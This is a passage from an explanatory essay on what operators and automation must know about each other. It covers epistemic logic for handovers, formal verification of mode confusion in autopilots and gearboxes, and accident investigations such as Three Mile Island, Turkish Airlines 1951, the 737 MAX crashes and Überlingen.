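One light has this much effect only because, in the model, the driver sees it the moment it comes on. If she might take a second to notice it, there is a fifth state, in which she has noticed the light. The car cannot tell state 5 from state 4, and the driver cannot tell state 4 from state 3. K_h K_a K_h p is then true only in state 5, and K_a K_h K_a K_h p is true in no state. Each further button press would add another level of knowledge, as Halpern and Moses found with messages.

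As the table shows, the driver never has K_h K_a p without K_h p, because whatever the car knows is true. Held values can be false, so the same does not follow for them. Suppose the car's map lists the lane as closed, but a road crew has reopened it. The driver can then know that the car holds "closed" although the lane is open.

This matters when she has to decide whether to override the car. If she should do so only when the car is acting on a false entry, her action requires that the car has the lane recorded as "closed" and that the lane is in fact open. By the principle, she must know both. She can read the entry on the screen, but she has to learn the state of the lane from another source, such as the view through the windscreen or a radio announcement. Displaying the entry more prominently would not tell her whether the lane is open.

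### Acting in order and acting together

In the four-state model, no rule required K_h K_a K_h p. Rules that put actions in order can create requirements of this kind. Suppose that the driver must acknowledge the closure before the car releases the steering, and that she must not steer until it has done so, because otherwise the two would fight over the wheel. Moses proved a theorem about such sequences, which has four conditions:

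- no agent performs its action unless the agent before it has already acted;
- each agent remembers having performed its own action;
- every action is conscious;
- the fact *p* is necessary for the first action, and once true it stays true.

Under these conditions, the first agent must know *p*, the second must know that the first knows *p*, the third must know that the second knows this, and so on. In the handover, *p* is the fact that the lane has closed, which stays true even if the lane reopens later. The driver needs K_h p to acknowledge, the car needs K_a K_h p to release the steering, and the driver needs K_h K_a K_h p to start steering. The proof applies the principle once for each action. The car may release the steering only if the driver has acknowledged, so it must know that she has. She acknowledges only when she knows *p*, so the car must know that she knows it. The same reasoning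 applies to her steering. The driver can appear twice in the sequence because the proof doesn't require the agents to be different.

A reverse requirement can therefore come from rules that do not mention knowledge. It arises whenever the machine must wait for a person's action and the person acts only if she knows something.

Nested knowledge may still not be enough to act safely. Suppose the car waits a second between registering the acknowledgement and releasing the steering. When the confirmation light comes on, the driver has K_h K_a K_h p, but steering at once would be too early. The light should therefore come on when the car releases the steering. Moses points out that this problem disappears if every agent acts at the first moment it has the required knowledge.

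Nested knowledge also requires communication. Moses cites Chandy and Misra's result that, in an asynchronous system, agents can gain such a chain of knowledge about a previously false *p* only through a chain of messages that passes through them in the same order. In such a system, a car can learn that its driver knows about a new closure only if information gets from her to the car. Agents with clocks and known limits on message delay can also learn from the passage of time, but they still need a specific pattern of communication.

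Simultaneous actions require common knowledge. Suppose the car must release the steering at the exact instant the driver takes it. Then each action is a necessary condition for the other. If *p* is necessary for the release, it is also necessary for the driver to take over, so she must know *p* when she does. Her knowing *p* is then necessary for the release, so the car must know that she knows it. The car's knowing this is in turn necessary for her to take over, so she must know that too, and so on without end. The two agents must therefore have common knowledge of *p*. Moses proved this for any group whose simultaneous actions are all conscious.

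Halpern and Moses had already shown that messages cannot create common knowledge if they might get lost, so no exchange over an unreliable channel can guarantee a perfectly simultaneous handover. The designer can give both agents a signal that they are certain to perceive at the same time, or can relax the simultaneity requirement.

Two papers examine what agents need to know or believe if they may act at different times. In *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023), one general sends another an emissary who is sure to arrive early enough for both to prepare an attack. They have common knowledge in the usual sense only after sundown, when it is too late to prepare. But each can safely prepare at a different moment, the first when she sends the emissary and the second when the emissary arrives. The paper redefines common knowledge to connect these two moments. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*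 (2023) similarly argues that people or machines can act jointly without ordinary common belief. They need only an "action-stamped" version, which concerns what each believes at the time of their own action and is the same as ordinary common belief if they act simultaneously. A handover that allows a few seconds of shared control would thus require a weaker form of common belief than an instantaneous one, though the emissary example depends on guaranteed delivery.

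### Controllers that act on what they know

The principle does not require any of the agents to be a person, and control theorists had used a similar idea for groups of machines well before Moses stated it. In *Know Means No*, Ricker and Rudie (2000) studied a plant that produces a sequence of events, some of which are illegal at certain points. Several controllers each observe some of the events and can block some of them. Together, without communicating, they must prevent every illegal sequence and allow every legal one. An event goes ahead unless a controller blocks it. Under the rule summarised in the title, a controller blocks an event if it knows the event is illegal and otherwise lets it happen.

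In a concrete version of one of their examples, a valve may open only after a pump has started. Controller 1 observes the valve but not the pump, controller 2 observes the pump but not the valve, and both can block the valve. At the start, controller 1 cannot rule out that the pump is already running, so it does not know that opening the valve would be illegal and does not block the valve. Controller 2 knows that the pump has not started, so it blocks the valve until the pump starts.

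Ricker and Rudie proved that controllers can solve such a problem if and only if, whenever an illegal event is about to happen, at least one controller that can block it knows that it is illegal. They had first tried a stronger condition, that some controller must always know whether each event is legal, but Joseph Halpern pointed out to them that some problems can be solved without meeting it. No controller needs to know that an event is legal, since events are allowed by default.

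The choice of default therefore determines who needs to know what. If events happen unless someone blocks them, some controller must know when something is wrong. If nothing can happen without permission, some controller must know that everything is in order. A human supervisor who intervenes only in emergencies is in the first situation, and one who has to approve each step is in the second.

If no controller knows enough on its own, they may know enough together. Ricker and Rudie give an example in which a query from one controller to the other settles whether to block an event. The controller that receives the query also learns from it, because it can work out what the other must have seen to be uncertain. In another example, an event is legal if A happened before B and illegal if B happened before A. One controller observes only A and the other only B, so once both events have happened,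 sharing what they saw does not reveal the order. If the controller that saw A immediately asks whether B has happened, the answer is useful only if B cannot happen while the query is on its way. A requirement that two agents share information must therefore state what they share and when.

*Do What You Know* (Ean and Rudie, 2021) extends this approach to controllers that can do more than block or allow an event. In this setting, which Yoo and Lafortune introduced, a controller can also make conditional decisions, such as allowing an event unless another controller blocks it. By the Knowledge of Preconditions principle, a controller can safely make this decision only if it knows that, if the event is illegal, another controller will know this and block it. So a machine may need to know what another machine knows, for the same reason that a car may need to know what its driver knows.

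In earlier work, the condition for a solution to exist was only loosely connected to what each controller should do. Ean and Rudie wrote the condition so that each part corresponds to one available decision. This makes it easier for the designer to see how to change the requirements when a problem has no solution. They also point out that a controller whose decision is "don't know" may still know something useful. Their framework assumes that a controller makes the same decision after any two sequences that look alike to it, a property Moses calls conscious action.

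A model checker is a program that can test whether statements about nested knowledge are true by exploring every state of a model. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled by Epistemic Process Calculus*, used one on a model of a ground station that orders drones to attack a target. The text describes three drones, but the formal model contains only drones 0 and 1. The checker confirmed that the agents can act so that, in the next state, drone 0 knows that drone 1 knows that drone 0 has received the order. It also found that they cannot bring about a state in which every agent knows that drone 0 has hit the target, because each drone reports its hit only to the station.

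The positive result about nested knowledge follows from the model's assumption that the station's order always reaches both drones at the same time. If drone 1 could miss the order, drone 0 would be in the same state whether or not drone 1 had received it, and the formula would be false. Nothing in the model depends on this knowledge, since each drone attacks after receiving the order, whatever the other knows, so in the terms of the 2013 question the statement is meaningful but not useful.

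The paper's results about distributed knowledge also need careful reading, because Yu and colleagues define it as knowledge that at least one member of the group has. Under the usual definition, which Ricker and Rudie follow, a group can also have distributed knowledge of a fact that no member knows, as with the bad state of the Therac-25. A checker that uses the narrower definition would miss such cases.

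### When the rule allows some failures

The principle applies to rules that allow no exceptions. Sensors make mistakes, so designers often require only that a condition hold with some minimum probability, for instance that the driver be aware of the lane closure in at least 99% of handovers. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) investigates what an agent must believe when it acts under such a rule.

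They use an example in which Alice and Bob have to fire together, and each message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost. When Alice fires, the probability that both fire must be at least 95%. Once she has received the signal to go, she sends Bob two messages. He replies "Yes" and fires if at least one of them arrives, and otherwise he replies "No" and does not fire. Alice fires in any case. Both messages get lost only 1% of the time, so Bob fires with her 99% of the time, and the protocol satisfies the rule. But Alice sometimes fires after receiving a "No", when she is certain that Bob will not. When Alice fires, there are three possibilities:

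| What Alice receives | Probability | Her degree of belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

Her average belief is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which equals the probability that Bob fires with her. The main theorem of Zamir and Moses is that an agent's average degree of belief in a condition when it acts equals the probability that the condition is true when it acts, provided that the action and the condition satisfy a form of independence. This independence can fail if the agent chooses its action partly at random, but Zamir and Moses think that it holds in most practical cases.

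The agent must therefore usually have a strong belief in the condition when it acts. If the condition is true with probability 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then the agent's degree of belief in it is at least 1 − ε in at least a fraction 1 − ε of those cases. If the agent's belief fell short of certainty by more than ε in more than a fraction ε of them, its average belief would fall short by more than ε², which contradicts the theorem. For a 99% rule, ε is 0.1, so the agent must be at least 90% confident in at least 90% of the cases where it acts. Zamir and Moses say that such an agent "probably approximately knows" the condition.

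This is weaker than one might expect, because an agent's belief may only rarely reach the required probability. Under a 95% rule, for example, an agent could have a belief of 0.949 in 98% of cases and be certain in the other 2%, which averages just over 0.95.

A car that hands over to an aware driver 995 times out of 1,000 satisfies a 99% rule, even if the other five times it hands over to a driver it has detected is asleep. To exclude such handovers, a designer has to set a minimum belief for each handover, in addition to a success rate across all of them. Zamir and Moses mention a similar legal rule, under which a judge may convict a defendant only if she is convinced of his guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A high rate of correct verdicts overall would not excuse a conviction she knew to be wrong.

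Nested knowledge remains useful in protocols that allow a small chance of failure. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) studies a protocol in which agents try to agree on an attack over an unreliable channel. The paper shows that each agent's numerical level in the protocol measures the depth of its nested knowledge. An agent at level 1 knows the basic fact, an agent at level 2 also knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

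Probabilistic requirements are also only as reliable as the probabilities they use. Zamir and Moses assume that every uncertain event in the system has a known probability. They point out that if nothing determines how likely Alice is to receive the go signal, Bob, having heard nothing from her, has no well-defined degree of belief about whether she is firing. Similarly, a car has no well-defined degree of belief that its driver is aware of a closure unless someone has measured how often drivers who behave as she does have noticed the alert.

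## Design methods: working out what a given system's operator and automation must be told

The Knowledge of Preconditions principle was easy to apply to the lane closure because the model had only four states. A real autopilot can have thousands, and most of the differences between them do not matter to the pilot. Several research groups have developed ways to calculate which ones do. Engineers who build teams of people and robots instead fill in a table, which also covers what the machine needs from the person.

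### What the operator can do without

Suppose a gearbox has five internal states: two in low gear (L1 and L2), two in medium (M1 and M2) and one in high (H). It switches by itself between L1 and L2, and between M1 and M2, and the dashboard does not show these changes. The driver can push a lever up or down, or press the accelerator to the floor. A dash means the action does not change the gear.

| State | Lever up | Lever down | Accelerator to the floor |
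|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | M1 | – | – |
| L2 | H | – | – |
| M1 | H | L1 | – |
| M2 | H | L1 | – |
| H | – | – | M1 |

The driver needs to know whether the gearbox is in L1 or L2, because pushing the lever up gives medium gear from L1 and high gear from L2. She does not need to distinguish M1 from M2, because every action has the same result in both.

In general, a display can show two internal states as one if they meet three conditions:

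- the operator's task does not require her to tell them apart;
- the same actions have an effect in both;
- each action or visible change leads from the two states to states that the display can also show as one.

The last condition makes the problem hard to solve by inspection, because two states may look equivalent now and differ only in what happens three steps later.

### Comparing the machine with the user's idea of it

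In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann check whether an existing machine, display and manual fit together. They first model all the machine's states and events, including those the user cannot see. The designer also specifies which groups of states the user must tell apart, which in the gearbox example are the three gears. They then write a second model containing only what the display and manual lead the user to believe. The gearbox manual might say that there are three gears and that pushing the lever up or down selects the next higher or lower one.

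The third step is to run the two models together. An event that the user can see changes the state of both models, while a hidden event changes only the machine model. This produces a set of pairs, each with a machine state and what the user believes at that moment. Three faults can appear in these pairs.

- In an *error state*, the user believes that the machine is in one mode when it is in another.
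- In a *blocking state*, the machine will respond to an action that is missing from the user's model.
- In an *augmenting state*, the user's model includes a response that the machine will not make.

The gearbox has all three kinds of state. The driver starts in L1 and correctly believes that she is in low gear. The gearbox then drifts to L2. She pushes the lever up and believes that she is in medium, but the gearbox is in high, so this is an error state. If she pushes the lever up from L1 instead, she reaches medium, and a second push takes her to high. There she expects pushing the lever down to select medium, but nothing happens, which makes this an augmenting state. If she presses the accelerator to the floor, the gearbox drops to medium, which makes this a blocking state because the manual does not mention the change.

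Two more sentences in the manual would fix the augmenting and blocking states, but no manual can fix the error state, because L1 and L2 look the same to the driver. The designer has to add a light that distinguishes the two or change the gearbox so that both lead to medium. Displaying the current gear on the dashboard would show the driver her mistake only after she had made it.

Degani and Heymann's own example also has five machine states, a user model with three states (A, B and C) and an event that the user cannot see. When the two models run together, eleven of the fifteen possible pairs of machine and user-model states occur. Machine state 3 occurs with all three user-model states, so a user who has followed her model correctly could believe the system is in A, B or C while the machine is in state 3. The combined model contains an error state and a point at which the user model blocks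 two of the machine's events.

### Building the smallest correct display

In 2007 Heymann and Degani published an algorithm that generates a display and a manual from a model of the machine. The display must be correct, meaning that it never misleads the user about the modes that matter for her task, and succinct, meaning that it makes no more distinctions than correctness requires.

The designer rules out pairs of states that the display must not merge, and the gearbox is small enough to do this by hand. Its five states form ten pairs. Eight of these combine states in different gears, which the driver must distinguish to do her task, so the designer crosses them out first. That leaves L1 with L2 and M1 with M2. Pushing the lever up takes L1 to M1 and L2 to H, a pair already crossed out, so L1 and L2 must also remain separate. Every action takes M1 and M2 to the same state, so the display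 can merge them. The smallest correct display therefore has four indications.

On larger machines, the information the operator needs can change with the phase of the task. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) recalls that Degani and Heymann found a case in an autopilot then in use where pilots could not accurately predict the consequences of certain actions.

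Suppose an aircraft is climbing from 8,000 to 10,000 feet. Its autopilot starts to level off before 10,000 feet, at an altitude that depends on how fast the aircraft is climbing. If the pilot selects a new altitude during this manoeuvre, the autopilot goes to that altitude only if it is above the one where levelling off began. Otherwise the autopilot returns to a climb with no upper limit. At 9,400 feet, a controller tells the pilot to go back to 9,200. If levelling off began at 9,000 feet, the aircraft descends to 9,200 as she expects. If it began at 9,300 feet, the aircraft climbs past 10,000.

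The two cases look identical to a pilot whose display does not show the altitude at which levelling off began. She needs that altitude only while the aircraft is levelling off, and only to see whether a new selection would be above or below it. A mark on the altitude scale that disappears when the aircraft is level would be enough.

### Mental models that allow full control

Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2011), in *A Formal Framework for Design and Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction*, built a similar method into JavaPathfinder, a software verification tool. They proposed using it to check designs and to generate user manuals and recovery procedures. The method distinguishes commands, which the operator gives; observations, which are outputs she can see; and internal actions, which are hidden from her.

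A mental model is the simplified picture of the machine that an operator works from. It allows *full control* if, after every sequence of commands and observations, the commands she thinks are possible are exactly those that are possible, and the observations she thinks are possible include all those that can occur. The model may include extra observations because expecting a message that never appears does little harm. It may not include extra commands because an operator who gives a command that the machine ignores may think that something has happened.

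Some machines have no full-control mental model, because a hidden event can change which commands are possible. Even an operator who remembers everything she has seen may then not know which commands she can use next. This result is stronger than Moses and Shamo's proof for the Therac-25, which assumed that the operator relied only on the current screen. When a full-control model exists, it may require the operator to remember a lot.

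*State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) applies the method to a partial model of the Boeing 777 autopilot that NASA's Ames Research Center had built in a prototyping tool. The model consisted of 38 tables of rules and was too large to analyse in full, so the researchers analysed parts of it and simplified quantities that could take infinitely many values. One part had 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions. Its smallest full-control mental model had 25 states and 180 transitions, so more than 99 per cent of the distinctions between states made no difference to controlling that part.

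In the table that governed airspeed, the algorithm failed to produce a mental model and returned a sequence of events showing why. The researchers traced the failure by hand to a potential mode confusion, where the operator believes the system is in a mode other than its actual one. They do not say whether pilots had experienced this confusion.

Full control concerns only which commands work and which outputs can follow, so it can miss differences that matter for safety. In the two runs of the Therac-25 model, the screen is the same during treatment whether the edit was lost or registered. If the same keys work and the same messages can follow, the smallest full-control model merges the two runs, although the patient is receiving an overdose in the one with the lost edit. Degani and Heymann's method would separate them only if someone had listed "processed" and "unprocessed" prescriptions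 among the things that the operator must tell apart.

The method also assumes that the operator sees every observation her next step depends on. Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis point out in *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control* that full-control models represent a perfect operator's understanding and do not describe how a real operator should acquire it. Their chapter examines how to divide such a model into parts for teaching.

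### Searching for surprises in an autopilot

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, started from a surprise in a NASA study, in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of two airliners, the DC-9 and the MD-88. One crew received clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set the new altitude, which armed the autopilot's "capture", the function that stops the climb at the set altitude. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot entered a separate levelling-off mode, which automatically disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of levelling-off mode, and nothing remained to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," said the captain as the aircraft passed its assigned altitude. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that this could happen was that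 one window on the display had changed from "ALT" to blank.

Rushby described the autopilot as a small state machine. He then wrote down a plausible mental model of it, in which the capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. The program Murφ searched every possible sequence of events for one after which the two models differed on whether the aircraft would stop at the altitude. It found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds.

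Everett Palmer, who had reported the incident, had already analysed it by hand with Nancy Leveson, and they had suggested a repair. Rushby applied the repair to his model and searched it again, as he did after each further change.

| Version of the autopilot | Disagreement that the search found |
|---|---|
| Original | The pilot changes the rate of climb during levelling off. The aircraft will not stop, but the pilot expects it to. |
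| Capture stays armed until the aircraft holds an altitude (the suggested repair) | The pilot presses the button to hold the current altitude. This disarms the capture, but the pilot expects it to stay armed. |
| The hold button no longer disarms the capture | The pilot presses the capture button again during levelling off. The capture is disarmed, but the aircraft still levels off. |
| The autopilot ignores the capture button during levelling off | None |

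Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other desired behaviour, but their analysis did not identify the problem with the hold button. Rushby sees finding such problems as an advantage of exhaustive search, since test pilots in a simulator can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can reverse the pilot's belief about the capture at any moment. The search then found many disagreements. He added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct after each action, although it could still be wrong in between. The pilot must know whether the capture is armed, and the light meets this operator requirement whenever a decision depends on it.

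These models had only 7 to 14 states, and Rushby wrote that he had "no idea" whether his description matched the real autopilots. His approach also doesn't cover operators who can't recall the right mental model or have too much to attend to. However, it suggests a way to measure complexity. Rushby argues that if even the simplest adequate mental model needs many states, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably. By that measure, a 25-state model for one part of an autopilot is a cause for concern, even if producing it was an achievement.

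Similar checks can also find faults in a written specification. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, looked for ambiguities that could confuse drivers. They found 23 transitions for which the specification did not determine a single outcome, so two cars built to it could behave differently. They traced these to three major ambiguities. In another 52 transitions, the system did not communicate its internal state effectively to the driver, violating at least one property of a clear interface.

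### One row of a table, read in both directions

All these methods work out what the operator needs to know. The mathematics would also work if the roles were reversed, with the operator as the "machine" and the automation as the "user" who must keep track of her. The lane-closure model was a small example, since the driver noticing the alert was a hidden event for the car. But nobody can supply rules for a pilot's behavior like the 38 tables that designers can supply for an autopilot's.

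Interdependence analysis, which Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues developed for teams of people and robots, does not need such a model. The analyst divides a job into tasks and lists what each one requires, such as sensing something or making a decision. For each requirement, the analyst rates whether each team member, human or machine, can meet it alone, can meet it but not reliably, needs help, or cannot meet it. The analyst also rates whether another member could help. Wherever one member depends on another or could benefit from help, the analyst asks what each must be able to observe and predict about the other, and what each must be able to direct the other to do.

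In the MD-88 climb, for example, the task is to stop at the altitude that air traffic control assigned. The autopilot performs this task, and the pilot supports it by setting the altitude and stepping in if the aircraft is not going to stop there.

| | What the pilot needs from the autopilot | What the autopilot needs from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The altitude it holds as its target, and whether it will stop there | Whether the pilot has noticed that levelling off has begun |
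| Predict | Whether a change in the rate of climb will cancel the stop | Whether the pilot means to cancel the stop by changing the rate of climb |
| Direct | A way to order it to level off now | A way to ask the pilot to confirm before it cancels the stop |

The pilot's column matches what Rushby's search found. The autopilot's column contains reverse requirements, which his model could not produce because his autopilot does the same thing whatever the pilot believes. At least one of these requirements would have been feasible to meet. People take longer than a tenth of a second to react to what they see, so the captain cannot have changed the rate of climb in response to the new mode. An autopilot that recorded the time of each event could have detected this, kept the stop in place, and asked whether the captain wanted to cancel it.

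The autopilot also needs the altitude that air traffic control actually assigned, which the table leaves out. If the pilot mishears the controller or dials the wrong number, the autopilot will stop at the dialed altitude. No step in the method reveals that this entry is missing, so whether the analyst adds it depends on experience. Within the limits of his model, Rushby's search did not depend on experience in this way, and it found two problems that nobody had asked about.

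The table also doesn't show which entries are necessary and which would only be helpful. The Knowledge of Preconditions principle can sort them. For example, the autopilot must know the pilot's intention only if a rule forbids it to cancel a stop unless the pilot intends it to. A designer could use the table to find facts that the operator and automation might need to know about each other, turn the important ones into rules, and check a small model of each rule.

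### How far verification has come

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model has a property or finds a case where it does not. By 2013 it had become an established research tool for these problems. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) reviewed its use. Researchers had applied it to the usability of interfaces, to mode confusion, and to the safety of systems whose operators followed a modelled set of tasks. Its main weakness was that it handled large systems less well than simulation did. The Boeing 777 model ran into the same limit a year later.

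Later work has tried to model human behavior more realistically. Earlier proofs about human error showed whether a mistake could ever cause harm, but a designer with a limited budget also wants to know how likely that harm is. Bolton, Zheng and Kang therefore added the probability of mistakes to the analysis in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*. This brings verification closer to rules that tolerate a small rate of failure.

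CMU SODA, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to the sharp boundaries between modes in these mental models. Its *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction* describes a project on "fuzzy" state machines, in which a person can be in a mode to a degree between 0 and 1. A pilot who is fairly sure that the capture is armed would fit such a model better than Rushby's, where belief is either on or off. The project's description does not report any results, so it is unclear whether fuzzy models predict confusion better.

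Cockpits also contain more than one person and more than one automated system. Philippe Palanque, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, considers such groups in his November 2025 position paper, *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming*. He asks designers to specify who performs each activity, what information and equipment each member uses or shares, who has authority, who can transfer control, and who is responsible for the results. The information includes the automation's own state, and he warns that withholding it can lead to automation surprises.

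Palanque also sets out a scale of seven relationships between people and systems. In the third, the person delegates tasks to the system and monitors it, as in supervisory control. In the fifth, the system gives tasks to the person and monitors how well she performs them. A system in that position would need the information in the right-hand column of the table above, which the verification methods cannot yet derive. Palanque names the verification of mixed groups as a key issue and recommends Petri nets, a mathematical notation for processes that run at the same time. He says designers often overlook this work.

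## Accident investigations: failures in what operators and automation knew about each other

Verification uses a model to predict when an operator will lack a fact she needs. After an actual failure, accident investigators use recordings, wreckage and interviews to work out what information people and machines had. Their reports on a nuclear accident, three air crashes and a mid-air collision all describe a person or machine that lacked a needed fact, but the investigators did not always think that supplying it was the best remedy.

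### Three Mile Island: a light that showed a command

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in a reactor's cooling system at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened as intended to release it. When the pressure fell again, the valve stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators believed the valve had closed. BTW Media reports that they stopped the leak about two hours and twenty-two minutes later by closing a second valve downstream.

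The control system, like the operators, lacked the information that the valve was still open. The system's state was the same whether or not the valve had closed on command, so showing the operators everything the system held about the valve would not have helped them. The plant needed a sensor on the valve itself. In Moses and Shamo's terms, the system was unsound because the operators' rule for reading the light was false whenever the valve stuck. The commission recommended reviewing the information that equipment gives operators, and its examples included an indication of the actual position of valves.

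According to BTW Media, the operators also had evidence from a hotter than normal drain pipe, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling pressure in the cooling system. Someone with time to combine these readings might have concluded that water was escaping, but no instrument combined them. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room, and the President's Commission counted this among the poor practices management had allowed.

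The operators might have overlooked even a correct indicator. Fourteen seconds into the accident, one of them missed two lights showing that closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951: a false height that the engines obeyed

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine people died, including the three pilots. In *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the Dutch Safety Board traced the accident to a chain of events that began with a faulty radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground.

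The aircraft had two of these altimeters. During the approach, the left one read −8 feet, although the aircraft was far above the ground. The captain's display showed this reading, while the first officer's showed the correct height from the right altimeter. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, normally uses the left altimeter. It switches to the right one only if the left system detects an error in itself, and the left system had classified −8 feet as valid.

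The autothrottle has a mode for the last moments of a landing, which reduces thrust to a minimum once the height is below 27 feet and other conditions are met. The false reading activated this mode as the aircraft began to descend from 2,000 feet. Meanwhile the autopilot, which was using the correct height, held the aircraft on its path to the runway by raising the nose as the speed fell.

At 460 feet, the control columns shook to warn of an approaching stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took control, and the autothrottle, which was still on, moved the levers back to idle within about a second. The pilots selected full thrust nine seconds after the warning, when the aircraft was at about 350 feet. Boeing's tests showed that recovering from a stall takes about 500 to 800 feet of altitude.

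The crew knew that the altimeter was wrong. A third pilot, observing because the first officer was still in training, had pointed it out to the captain. But the crew did not know that the autothrottle was using the altimeter's readings. The Board concluded that they "could not have known about it", because the 737's pilot manuals and training did not describe the connection.

Requiring the crew to know what the autothrottle knew would not have covered this case. The aircraft was not below 27 feet, so the autothrottle could not have known that it was. The crew already knew that the reading of −8 feet was wrong, but they also needed to know that the autothrottle was using it.

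This gap differed in kind from that of the Therac-25 operator, whose screen looked the same whether or not the machine had processed her edit. The captain's display showed −8 feet and "RETARD", the autothrottle's mode label. An engineer who knew the design could have worked out from these what was happening, so the pilots had the signals but lacked a rule for interpreting them, which training could have given them.

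It is less certain that they would have used it in time. They were approaching the correct descent path from above, so they expected low thrust and falling speed for about the first 75 of the last 100 seconds before the stall warning. Nothing on the voice recorder suggests that anyone noticed "RETARD". The Board cites research showing that pilots do not actively look at these mode labels. While working through a checklist, the crew also missed the amber frame that began flashing around the speed reading nine seconds before the stall warning.

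The Board made eleven recommendations, but none was to tell pilots which altimeter the autothrottle uses. It recommended that Boeing make the altimeters more reliable and that regulators ensure the autothrottle responds better to false height readings. It also recommended assessing an audible low-speed warning, which would alert a crew to the danger even if they did not understand its cause. Most of the other recommendations concern stall training, fault reporting, and air traffic control.

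In its analysis, however, the Board criticised Boeing for keeping pilots uninformed. In 2004, Boeing had added a warning to a flight preparation guide that if a radio altimeter was not working, crews should not use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for landing. The crew of flight 1951 had no reason to consult this guide, because nobody had recorded a fault before departure.

Boeing gave several reasons for not adding a procedure to the handbook that pilots use in flight. A checklist must start from a failure that the crew can readily identify, and this fault triggered no alert. The fault was too complex for one checklist to cover every case, and switching off the autothrottle would give up a system that has a backup. The Board accepted that the handbook might be the wrong place for the information, but thought that Boeing could have sent pilots a bulletin, and Boeing could not explain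 why it had not.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a function missing from the pilots' picture

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. Both planes had the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It activated based on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

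In both aircraft, MCAS took this angle from a single sensor that was giving false values. A summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, also describes the function as "undisclosed". AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reports that Boeing had never told the pilots how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned.

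As with the altimeter, the pilots needed to know the false value that the automation held, and this requirement has three parts:

- that a function exists which moves the nose according to the angle of attack;
- that the function relies on one sensor;
- that this sensor's value is now false.

A manual can supply the first two parts, but only instruments can supply the third, for instance by comparing the sensor with the one on the other side of the aircraft. The Lion Air crew lacked the first part, so they could not have made sense of the other two.

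Information about MCAS had been available to pilots for months by the time of the second crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* recounts that Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided within weeks of the Lion Air accident that operators needed information about the system, including how to counteract it. Regulators around the world ordered airlines to give pilots specific instructions but did not require formal training.

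Investigators still disagree about how much this information mattered. The summary of EAIB's *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (2022), the official Ethiopian investigation, attributes the loss of control to false input from a single sensor. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had given all operators the information four months before the crash. It also argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time. France's investigators also published comments, a step Flightradar24 describes as highly unusual for both agencies.

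KNKT concluded that Lion Air's pilots should have had information and alerts to help them understand the system. The second crash suggests that information alone was a weak remedy, because a crew that has read about a function may still have to recognise it within seconds, among other warnings, when it misbehaves. During the worldwide grounding that followed, Boeing also changed MCAS itself so that it compares both sensors.

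### Überlingen: a controller and a collision-avoidance system

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on board both aircraft. Both were flying at about 36,000 feet under the control of a single air traffic controller in Zurich. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and gives the pilots spoken advice. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their systems coordinate so that one crew is advised to climb and the other to descend.

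BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, reconstructs the last minute to the second.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins to instruct the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 feet. |
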